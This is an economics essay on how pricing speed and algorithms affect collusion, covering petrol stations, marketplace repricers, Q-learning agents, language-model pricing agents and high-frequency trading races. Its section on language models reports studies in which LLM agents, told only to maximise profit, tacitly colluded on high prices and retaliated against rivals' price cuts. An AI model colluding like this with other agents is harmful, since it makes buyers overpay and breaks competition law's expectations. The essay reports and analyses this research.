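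Antitrust law does little to address this. As Baker explained, American courts look for negotiation and an exchange of assurances, and it isn't illegal for one firm to follow another's price. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), MacKay and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein argue that regulators have concentrated too much on collusion, since a single firm with better software can start the rise in prices.

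### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence on what happens when several rivals start reacting quickly comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, the law has required stations to report every price change to the government in real time, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. The law was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also gives every station an exact and immediate record of its rivals' prices.

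Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. They had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain that they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed sharply within four weeks. The measures were the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to oil prices and the response to the weather. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

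Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others, perhaps because they have better managers. To account for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, which reflects decisions at the brand's headquarters more than conditions at any one station. They estimated that the software raised margins by roughly 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them had adopted the software than when none had.

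In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that in areas with two petrol stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre (about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank) when both stations adopted automated pricing, but didn't change when only one did. Where both had adopted it, a station was more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

This result fits the instant-matching explanation well. If the gains had come from better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices, isolated stations should have gained too, but they didn't. The result fits Brown and MacKay's example of one fast seller less well, since a single adopter should have been enough to raise prices. One possible reason is that petrol stations often changed prices several times a day before they had the software, so a station without it may not have been slow enough for a single adopter to have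 that effect.

The timing also suggests that speed wasn't the whole cause. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted automated pricing. Faster responses were among the signs the researchers used to date adoption, so the stations were probably reacting faster well before margins rose. Assad and colleagues think the programs needed the year to learn that undercutting isn't profitable, as learning algorithms do in simulated markets.

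The researchers inferred adoption from prices, so they may have counted some stations that changed their behaviour for other reasons. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If rivals share a supplier, the supplier could coordinate their prices directly, and speed would matter less. Plaintiffs in more than 20 American lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of similar coordination.

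### Undercutting and price cycles

On online marketplaces, fast pricing often leads first to a price war. Many small sellers offer the same product and rent "repricers", programs that change prices by simple rules. A popular rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest rival. Musolff compared prices before and after sellers adopted repricers in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*. The sellers cut their own prices by about 17%, and the market price fell by almost 10%.

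Matching a rival's price has the opposite effect from undercutting it, even by a cent. If your rival charges $20 and you match it, your rival has no reason to respond again. If you charge $19.99 instead, a rival with the same rule charges $19.98, and so on until one program reaches the lowest price it allows.

At the bottom, a seller earns very little and may do better by raising its price back to $20. It briefly loses its customers, but the rival's program then raises its own price to $19.99, and prices start to fall again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described it in the nineteenth century. In 1988 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that it can be an equilibrium between two sellers who take turns changing their prices. Petrol prices in many places follow the same pattern, rising steeply and falling slowly.

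Repricing companies sell "resetting" rules, which sellers use to raise their prices regularly in the hope that competitors will follow. Musolff found that where a product had fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after one seller adopted a resetting rule. Resetting is presumably harder with more sellers because a single one that keeps its price low can keep the customers. In his model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, so widespread resetting would cost buyers a lot. But such cycles were still fairly rare in his data.

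Speed affects these cycles in a way that can help buyers. Suppose a program resets the price to $20 every midnight, two sellers then undercut each other by one cent at a time, and neither will go below $12. This is the average price over the day:

| One price cut every | Average price |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $16.40 |
| 1 minute | $14.22 |
| 10 seconds | $12.37 |
| 1 second | $12.04 |

When sellers undercut each other slowly, the price is still falling at the next reset, but when they undercut quickly, it reaches $12 within a quarter of an hour and stays there until midnight. To keep prices up, these sellers would need to reset more often or undercut more slowly. If the program instead reset the price whenever it reached $12, the whole cycle would speed up and the average price would stay close to $16.

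Some sellers do slow down. The Sling, a website about competition policy, lists ways in which repricers avoid price wars, including a delay before responding, similar minimum prices, and a rule to match rivals but never undercut them. Sellers could adopt all of these without contacting each other. In *Algorithms in the Wild*, part of a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Bramante used a custom-built repricer to test commercial ones on a real marketplace. The commercial repricers were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple rules could behave collusively under some market conditions.

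More recent evidence suggests that buyers sometimes gain. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) used data from nearly 2,400 product searches repeated over time on Amazon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. Sellers on Amazon compete for visibility as well as on price. If their programs compete less aggressively on both, the sellers spend less on advertising and may pass some of the saving on to buyers.

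### The $23 million book

Two pricing rules can also drive a price up without limit. In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen followed the prices and worked out what was happening, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

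Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy one from another seller if a customer ordered it, so it needed to charge more than it would pay for the book.

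Over one full round, the two rules multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of almost 27% a day. After n days, bordeebook's price was its starting price times 1.2684ⁿ. Ten days of this turn $2,198,177.95 into about $23.7 million, and on 18 April, ten days after Eisen started watching, the price did peak at $23,698,655.93. Then profnath noticed and brought its price back down.

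The price grew because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1%, the product would have been 0.9983 × 1.001 ≈ 0.9993, and the price would have fallen slowly. Any bordeebook multiplier above 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017, would have made the price grow.

At this rate, the price would have taken about eight weeks to rise from $40 to its peak, compared with less than a minute at one round per second. The daily rounds gave both sellers weeks to notice the problem, but neither did until the price had passed $23 million. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise at any speed.

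### What decides between high prices and price wars

The same arithmetic covers the other pairs of rules. Suppose seller 1 charges a + b × (seller 2's price), and seller 2 charges c + d × (seller 1's price). If b × d is less than 1, prices settle down, and seller 1 ends up charging

(a + bc)/(1 − bd).

Each round multiplies the distance from that price by b × d, so prices move further from it if b × d is more than 1.

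| Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | b × d | Where prices go |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 all week | $5 + half of seller 1's price | 0 | $15 and $12.50 |
| $5 + half of seller 2's price | $5 + half of seller 1's price | 1/4 | $10 each |
| $10 + a third of seller 2's price | $10 + a third of seller 1's price | 1/9 | $15 each |
| the same as seller 2 | the same as seller 1 | 1 | they stay where they are |
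| 1 cent less than seller 2 | 1 cent less than seller 1 | 1 | down, until they reach a floor |
| 0.9983 × seller 2's price | 1.270589 × seller 1's price | 1.27 | up without limit |

The length of a round doesn't appear in the formula. Once both sellers have chosen their rules, speed determines how quickly prices move toward where they end up. It can also change where they end up if one seller is too slow to respond to the other, as in the first row. That seller's price doesn't depend on its rival's, so the two can't keep reacting to each other's price changes.

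When both sellers respond by undercutting, prices fall until they reach about the higher of the two floors. If one seller's minimum is $15 and the other's is $12, the price war stops when the first seller reaches $15 and the second charges $14.99. The first seller then loses the sales and will be tempted to lower its floor. If both floors are well above cost, the sellers can keep undercutting each other and still make a good profit.

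In Musolff's appendix, a seller with an undercutting rule faces one with a resetting rule. If the undercutter's price floor is low enough, it has no effect on prices, because the resetting program always raises its price before the floor is reached. The seller who resets therefore controls both the top and the bottom of the cycle.

A firm can test its own pricing program before using it, but it usually can't see its rivals' rules. Neither of the two booksellers could have found the problem by checking only its own multiplier.

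## Learning agents that keep meeting the same partner

Repricers that undercut, match or reset prices follow rules that somebody wrote. A learning agent instead tries different prices, tracks what each one earns, and gradually settles on those that earn the most. If two learning agents end up charging high prices and punishing each other's price cuts, nobody programmed them to, and their owners may not know.

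### How trial and error can produce punishment

Most research on this uses Q-learning, a method from 1989. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. Each entry, Q, estimates the discounted profit from charging that price now and the best available prices afterwards. After every round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

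new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate, α, determines how much a single round changes the estimate.

Take the two shops that each earn $500 a day at a price of $15, and let δ be 0.95 per day. Staying at $15 for ever is worth 500/(1 − 0.95), or $10,000. One day a shop's agent tries $14, for which its estimate is also $10,000, and earns $800. But the rival usually responds to a price cut with several days of low prices, so the highest Q in the next situation is only $9,000. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is

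0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × (800 + 0.95 × 9,000) = $9,935.

That is less than $10,000, so the agent goes back to $15. The rival's punishment appears in the table only as lower profits in the days after a price cut, and the table contains nothing about threats or agreements.

An agent can't learn about a price without trying it, so at first it picks prices at random. The share of random choices then falls towards zero.

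Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that pairs of these agents learn to collude. The researchers simulated two sellers of similar products, with a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. The agents chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so each agent's table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. On a scale where 0 is the profit at competitive prices and 1 is the monopoly profit, the agents' profits ended up between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how the agents learned, and averaged 0.85 in the main experiment.

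High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a badly trained agent may charge too much because it hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents had finished learning, then forced one of them to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut reduced the agent's discounted profits, typically by 3–4%.

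The agents never learned grim trigger. While they were still experimenting, one of them would soon have cut its price by chance, and grim trigger would have trapped both in a long price war.

Prices stayed close to the competitive level when punishment couldn't work, either because the agents had no memory of past prices or because they gave future profits no weight (δ = 0). As δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, profits on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.85 to 0.16. So the weight placed on future profits affects even agents that have never calculated an equilibrium. Adding sellers weakened collusion more slowly than it usually does among people, with profits of 0.64 for three agents and 0.56 for four.

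### Learning time in rounds and in hours

At a typical setting, the agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. Learning takes this long partly because Q-learning updates only one entry in its table per round and has to visit each entry many times. Each agent is also learning about a rival that is still experimenting, and at this setting one price in twenty is still random after 300,000 rounds.

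Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reduced this to about 50,000 rounds in the same simulated market using soft actor-critic, a more modern method. This method replaces the table with neural networks, so a round at $1.80 also improves the estimate for $1.79, and it experiments more where its estimates are less certain.

How long this takes on the clock depends on how often the agents set prices:

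| One price every | 850,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| day | 2,300 years | 137 years |
| hour | 97 years | 5.7 years |
| minute | 19 months | 5 weeks |
| second | 10 days | 14 hours |

Machine speed can therefore make this kind of collusion practical. Agents that change prices every second could learn it overnight, while agents that change them daily would in practice never finish learning it.

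But Frick's faster agents colluded less reliably. Their profits averaged about 0.3, below the 0.4 that random pricing would have earned, and only about one run in ten exceeded 0.5. When Frick repeated the forced price cut, it was unprofitable in 36% of tests. (The abstract gives this as 36% of simulations, but in the tables each agent's price cut is a separate test.) In the other tests the cut raised profits, though usually by only hundredths of a percent. The share of unprofitable cuts had been 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level, so longer training didn't make punishment more common overall. In the successful cases, though, the agents punished the cut briefly and then gradually returned to high prices, much as the Q-learning agents did.

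Frick also tried a method that raised profits above 0.8 in only about 5,000 rounds. Those agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have undercut them without punishment.

The German petrol stations don't fit these figures well. Their margins began to rise about a year after they adopted pricing software, and a year of hourly prices is fewer than 9,000 rounds. Commercial programs may learn faster because they start from years of sales data, or something other than this kind of learning may have raised the margins.

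Faster price changes can also speed up learning only to a point. As Frick points out, a round has to last long enough for customers to respond to the new price. A shop with 200 customers a day makes a sale about every seven minutes. If its agent changed the price every second, more than 99% of rounds would contain no sale, and the agent would learn little from them. As with the help desk that reviewed its complaints too often, making more decisions doesn't produce more evidence. A busy marketplace has enough customers for short rounds. A firm can also train its agent in a simulated market, where only computing power limits the speed of learning, but how useful that training is depends on how closely the simulated rival resembles the real one.

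### Patience as a setting

Shorter rounds raise the discount factor δ for people because their patience per unit of time stays the same. A programmer sets a Q-learning agent's δ directly, and it applies to one round, however long that round is.

At δ = 0.95, a dollar earned 14 rounds from now counts about half as much as a dollar now. Fourteen rounds take two weeks if the agent sets prices daily and 14 seconds if it sets them every second. If a firm switches its agent from daily to per-second pricing without changing δ, the agent has the same incentive to cheat, but in clock time it discounts the future 86,400 times faster. Frick calculates that even δ = 0.99 per half hour implies that a dollar in a year's time is worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ dollars today.

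Speed lengthens an agent's shadow of the future only if its objective gives weight to the extra rounds. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, grim trigger needs a discount factor δ of about 0.40 to sustain monopoly prices. An agent that sets prices daily with δ = 0.35 falls short. If its owner switches to hourly prices and converts the daily δ to an hourly one, δ becomes 0.35^(1/24), or about 0.96, well above the threshold. If the owner leaves δ at 0.35, the agent still falls short.

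Converting the discount factor δ correctly causes a different problem at very high speed. An agent that sets one price a second needs a δ of about 0.9999994 to be as patient as it was with a δ of 0.95 per day. Each entry in its Q-table is then about 1.7 million times the profit from a single round, so one good or bad round hardly changes it. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened again as δ came very close to 1, which they attributed to a known failure of Q-learning.

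Frick avoids choosing δ by having the agents maximise their average profit per round, with no discounting. Such an agent gives later rounds full weight, however fast the rounds are played. It may be far more patient than its owner, for example if the owner plans to close the business next month.

### High prices without punishment

In the studies above, the same agents faced each other throughout. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested whether that matters by assigning partners at random. They used a simulated market like that of Calvano and colleagues, but with a smaller Q-learning table setting each agent's price. Four agents traded in sixteen two-seller markets for 8,000 rounds. Each agent kept the same rival in half of the runs, while in the other half the computer drew new pairs about every 50 rounds.

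In a test that Arslan and colleagues preregistered, keeping the same rival raised average profits over training by 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The increase appeared in all twenty comparisons.

Agents earned more with a permanent rival even when they had no way to punish a price cut, so the extra chances to retaliate against a permanent rival can't be the whole explanation. In half of the runs, the agents couldn't see their rival's prices, and their tables held no other information that could reveal a price cut. Profits in those runs were 0.53 with a permanent rival and 0.23 with changing ones. The average price was $1.66 compared with $1.58.

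By the end of training, the gap had grown to 0.52 when prices were hidden. When the agents could see prices, it had shrunk to 0.15, which could be chance. So when prices were visible, a permanent rival may mostly have made them rise sooner. Arslan and colleagues hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

These hidden-price agents weren't in equilibrium. In 80% of the cases tested with permanent rivals, an agent could have immediately earned more by cutting its price, and the rival wouldn't have responded. A smarter competitor would take advantage of this. Antitrust investigators who looked only for retaliation would find none, even though buyers were overpaying.

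One possible explanation is "spontaneous coupling", which Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza proposed in 2022. Two agents that always meet each other learn from the same sequence of rounds. When both happen to charge a high price, both earn well and raise their estimates at the same time. Their estimates can drift upwards together this way even though neither agent reacts to the other. If partners keep changing, an agent's lucky rounds coincide with those of a different rival each time, and the estimates don't move in step.

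Arslan and colleagues tested this using simpler agents, each just a Q-learning table. With only two agents, drawing new pairs changes nothing, so the effect should vanish, and it did. It also vanished when the agents updated their estimates for all prices in every round, which should prevent coupling. But prices should then also have fallen close to the competitive level, and they didn't. Adding more agents or having them experiment indefinitely changed the effect in the predicted direction, but by too little to rule out chance.

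Another prediction is that coupled agents end up with similar tables. Partners' tables did become more alike, but where prices were hidden, the tables of agents that had never met also became more alike, by about half as much. Overall, about half of the predictions were in the right direction. Many of the same results fit a competing explanation, that an agent with several rivals learns the best response to their average behaviour.

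The rise in profits seems to depend on having a single rival. In a further test, one permanent rival raised profits by 0.23 and three permanent rivals by only 0.05. Marketplaces that decide which agents deal with each other could use this to keep prices down, and they might not need to change partners very often. In one variation, the computer drew new pairs after only a quarter of the 50-round episodes, and profits were as low as when it drew them after every episode. Pairings of roughly 200 rounds were therefore too short to raise profits. At one price an hour, 200 rounds take more than a week, but at one price a second they take just over three minutes. A marketplace that changes partners once a day might therefore keep profits down among agents that set prices hourly but have no influence on those that set them every second.

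### Language models that set prices

Language models can reach high prices without the hundreds of thousands of rounds that Q-learning agents need, because their training text already covers markets, rivals and price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two models in the same kind of market as in the Q-learning studies and told each to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the rival was also a computer. The models still quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

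Small changes in wording had large effects. One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high under both, but the first version brought profits close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues also found evidence that the models kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. They rewound a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. When a rival cut its price, the models lowered theirs for several rounds, and this response faded over time. A later version of the study reports similar results with GPT-5.2, and with instructions to discount the future.

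Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied patience directly. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and wrote the discount factor into its instructions: 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. They call patience a "governance decision" that firms make when they set up an agent. Each row of the table averages ten runs:

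| Sellers | Price compared with $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about the same | 159 |
| Two patient | 22% higher | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% higher | 141 |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | 7% higher | 151 |
| Three patient | 36% higher | 208 |
| Four patient | 11% higher | 542 |
| Five patient | 3% higher | never within 1,000 |

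One short-sighted agent was enough to halve the price rise. The theory predicts this, since punishment in later rounds doesn't deter an agent that ignores those rounds.

The figures for larger groups understate the collusion because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. For five sellers, the same demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31. The five agents ended at about $1.51, so buyers were still paying roughly 15% more than the competitive price.

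A full run of 1,000 rounds took 48 to 72 hours, or about three to four minutes a round. Two patient agents needed nine hours or more to settle on their high price. By the definition Keppo and colleagues used, the last 100 rounds only confirmed that prices had stopped moving apart. Frick's agents would need about 14 hours if they set one price a second. The language models took over 170 times as long per round but finished sooner because they needed far fewer rounds.

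A discount factor stated in a prompt controls an agent's behavior less exactly than one in a formula. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Two short-sighted ones charged about $1.05, barely above their cost of $1 and well below the competitive price of $1.47. Even in a single round against a rival charging $1.05, an agent would have earned more by charging about $1.33. The short-sighted agents were right to charge less than the patient ones, but they went much too low. Telling patient agents to avoid collusion had almost the same effect, lowering the price to $1.04.

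The prompt has the same problem with time as the Q-learning table. A discount factor of 0.95 applies to a round, and the model may have no information about whether a round lasts a minute or a month. An instruction to maximise "long-term profit" doesn't specify a length of time. If the owner means profit over the next year, the instructions need to include that period and how often the agent will set prices.

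Arslan and colleagues found that language models, too, can respond to having a permanent partner. When the instructions left out the rival's price, two Qwen2.5 models earned 0.38 and 0.55 more on the profit scale with the same partner than with a new one each round. But models from two other families charged high prices whether or not their partner changed, and showing Qwen the rival's price made the results inconsistent.

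### Changing the chance of another round

If a relationship is equally likely to end at any moment, faster play lowers the chance that it ends before the next round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested how language models respond to this chance by entering them in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, with Axelrod's payoffs, against well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat. Before each move, the instructions gave the chance that the match would end after the current round.

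The second column of this table shows what these chances would mean for a relationship that lasts an hour on average:

| Chance of ending after each round | Time between rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 17 minutes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 83 minutes | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger needs a 50% chance of another round to sustain cooperation. Gemini's behaviour matched that threshold, as it mostly cooperated in the first two tournaments and almost never in the third. GPT-4o mini cooperated at every setting, and cooperated most at the one where cooperation made the least sense. Strategies that scored well gained copies from one phase of the tournament to the next. In the third tournament, GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

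Faster play would therefore have made Gemini much more cooperative, but only up to the point where the condition is easily met. It would not have changed how often GPT-4o mini cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the models' opponents changed as the populations did, so small differences in the table mean little. The fall from 77% to 2% is too large for these limitations to explain, and the models' written reasons often mentioned how long the match was likely to last.

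A model that cooperates at first may not continue. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 always defected after another agent had defected just once. Like grim trigger, this strategy would permanently end cooperation at the first error, and a fast program would soon make one. The games had a fixed number of rounds, so they don't show how GPT-4 would have behaved if it had expected more or fewer rounds.

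### Mixing people and different kinds of agent

Real markets rarely consist of identical agents that have learned together. Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning agent that had already learned to collude with another Q-learning agent. The two never settled on a stable price in 1,000 rounds. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still adapting. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning agent's price kept fluctuating, and the language model eventually lowered its own. By contrast, a large and a small version of the same language model colluded, with prices 21% above the competitive level, though they took more than twice as long to do so as two large ones.

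A single human seller may also be enough to bring prices down. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Prices range from 0, the sellers' cost, to 1. At first, every seller uses an AI agent, and the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, possibly with very high prices. Then one seller starts setting prices by hand. In the model, this person does about as well over time as they would have with the best single fixed price, which is a fairly modest standard.

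If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

(1 + ln N)/N,

where N is the number of sellers. That is 0.52 with five sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.10 with fifty.

This happens because a typical seller in a large market earns only a small part of the total profit. Since the agents were in equilibrium, the owner can't earn noticeably more by switching to manual pricing. But a person who meets that modest standard always gets a substantial share of the market's profit. Both can be true only if the total profit is small, so the price must be low. The price falls further if several people set prices by hand. With five people, its limit is about 0.09, however many AI agents remain.

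However, prices can stay high regardless of the number of sellers if the AI agents can tell which sellers have switched to manual pricing and adapt to them. The formula also allows a price of 0.85 with two sellers, so it offers little protection in the small markets where collusion is most likely.

Laboratory experiments with people and pricing algorithms are broadly consistent with this. Collina and colleagues cite two, by Normann and Sternberg and by Werner, in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In a third, by Schauer and Schnurr, mixed markets sometimes had lower prices than markets with only people, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

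In the model, however, the person and the AI agents all set new prices every round. Someone who updates prices by hand once a week while competing with agents that respond within seconds is more like the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's example, who charges more because any price cut would bring an immediate response.

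## Unequal speed and races to act first

A slow seller facing fast rivals can still share in the higher prices. In most other dealings, though, the slower player is easier to cheat, because quick punishment prevents cheating by both sides only if both can punish quickly.

### Two reaction lags

Call the players' reaction lags τ_A and τ_B. If A cheats, it earns π + g until B responds, so A cares about B's lag and not its own. Cooperation therefore has to meet two conditions:

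ρτ_B ≤ ln(1 + π/g), or A will cheat, and

ρτ_A ≤ ln(1 + π/g), or B will cheat.

A player's speed keeps its partner honest but does nothing to keep the player itself honest.

Suppose a buyer's program deals with a supplier's agent. Each earns $10 an hour while both cooperate, a lone cheater earns $20 an hour, and the relationship lasts an hour on average. The buyer's program responds to cheating within a second, but the supplier's agent needs a manager's approval to stop deliveries, which takes an hour to get.

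| | Time it can cheat before a response | Value of cheating | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 hour | $12.64 | $10 |
| Supervised agent | 1 second | about half a cent | $10 |

The program does better by cheating, and the supervised agent does far better by cooperating. If the buyer upgrades the program to respond within a millisecond, the only change is in the second row, where cheating was already pointless.

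A supplier that sees this coming won't cooperate in the first place, so the program loses its $10 as well. The two might still agree on a lopsided deal. Together they earn $20 an hour, and if cheating still brings an extra $10 an hour, the program stays honest as long as its share is at least

g × (e^(ρτ) − 1),

where τ is the supervised agent's lag. With a lag of one hour, that is $17.18, which leaves $2.82 for the supplier. If the manager took more than 66 minutes, even the whole $20 wouldn't be enough.

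The supplier could instead let its agent stop deliveries by itself and ask the manager only before resuming them. That cuts the lag to seconds, but the agent will sometimes stop deliveries because of an accident, and the manager will have to sort it out.

### Sniping on stock exchanges

In these examples, an agent benefits from being fast enough, but in a race only the first agent to act benefits, and a difference of a millionth of a second can decide who is first.

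Firms that trade on a stock exchange post quotes, which are standing offers to buy at one price or sell at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is what the firm earns from investors who want to trade. A quote is stale if the stock's value has changed and the firm hasn't yet withdrawn the quote. If a share on offer at $10.00 is suddenly worth $10.10, the first firm to buy it gains 10 cents at the expense of the firm that posted the quote. Traders call this sniping. It is often set off by a change in another price. For example, when S&P 500 futures move in Chicago, firms race to snipe quotes for every fund and contract that follows the index.

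Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on exchange rules. Exchanges accept messages at any moment and process them one at a time. Suppose N equally fast firms see the same news at the same time. The firm with the stale quote tries to cancel it, and the other N − 1 try to snipe it by trading at the old price. Each message is equally likely to be processed first, so the quote gets sniped with probability (N − 1)/N. With five firms that is 80%, whether their messages take a millisecond or a microsecond.

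Investors end up paying for this. Take a stock whose value jumps up or down by 10 cents once a minute, and let four investors a minute each buy or sell one share. Each pays half the spread, h. A successful sniper gains 10 − h cents. Any of the five firms can choose to quote or to snipe, so in equilibrium the two must be equally profitable:

4h − (4/5)(10 − h) = (1/5)(10 − h).

This simplifies to 4h = 10 − h, so h is 2 cents. Each firm earns 1.6 cents a minute, and the investors pay 8 cents a minute, which equals the sniping prize. The number of firms cancels out, and the equation doesn't include their speed. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) gives the general version of this condition. Without sniping, competition in the same model would reduce the spread to zero.

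The profit from acting first therefore doesn't shrink as firms get faster. Budish and his coauthors examined price gaps from 2005 to 2011 between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, and found that the arms race hadn't eliminated the profits. The computer scientist Michael Wellman (2016) points out in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* that when trading is continuous, even the smallest difference in speed matters.

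In 2010 a company called Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete. Budish, Cramton and Shim describe such spending as a prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose two firms share a prize of $100 million a year, and a faster link costs $30 million a year. If only one firm has the link, it wins every race. These are their profits in millions, with A's first:

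| | B doesn't buy the link | B buys the link |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't buy the link** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **A buys the link** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

Each firm does better by buying the link whatever the other does, so both buy it. They then win the same share of races as before but end up $30 million worse off.

New firms can also join the race. In Budish's model, they keep joining until total spending on speed equals the prize. If speed costs each firm 1.6 cents a minute in the earlier example, there is room for five firms. If that cost halves, there is room for ten, and investors still pay 8 cents a minute.

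### How often firms race, and what it costs

Races are hard to measure because ordinary market data show only successful orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange records that also included failed attempts to trade or cancel. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages. They counted an event as a race if at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and their messages arrived too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first.

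On average, each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and by 79 on average. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races in a typical stock lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

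The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and his coauthors estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or 5 pence for every £1,000 traded. They calculate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17%. If other stock markets are similar, the prizes add up to about $5 billion a year worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race. That is a lot of money for the firms, but a small cost for someone saving for retirement. Trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, and the races offset only part of that saving.

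Slower firms bore much of the direct loss. The six firms that won the most races took 80% of the shares that changed hands in them, but had posted only 42% of the quotes. In the model, a slow firm loses every race over its own quotes because it can never cancel in time. It can still break even by earning enough from investors between races, which passes the cost on to them.

*Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a similar result from dark pools, private trading venues that often take their prices from public exchanges. High-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96–99% of the trades made there at out-of-date prices.

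Newer data from ordinary exchanges tend to omit the traders who lose races. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined trading at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, where separate transactions sometimes occur within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data can't confirm it.

Blockchains publicly record failed attempts to act first. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studies Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions before recording them on the Ethereum blockchain. Messages to Arbitrum are randomly delayed, so a faster connection helps less than it does on a stock exchange. Traders instead send many copies of the same transaction, hoping one gets in first, and pay a fee for each copy that fails.

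Arbitrum then began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start, which the winner keeps for one minute. Wasteful duplicate transactions fell and the platform's revenue rose relative to similar networks. Traders without the head start failed more often when competing for the same opportunities.

### Why the firms don't call a truce

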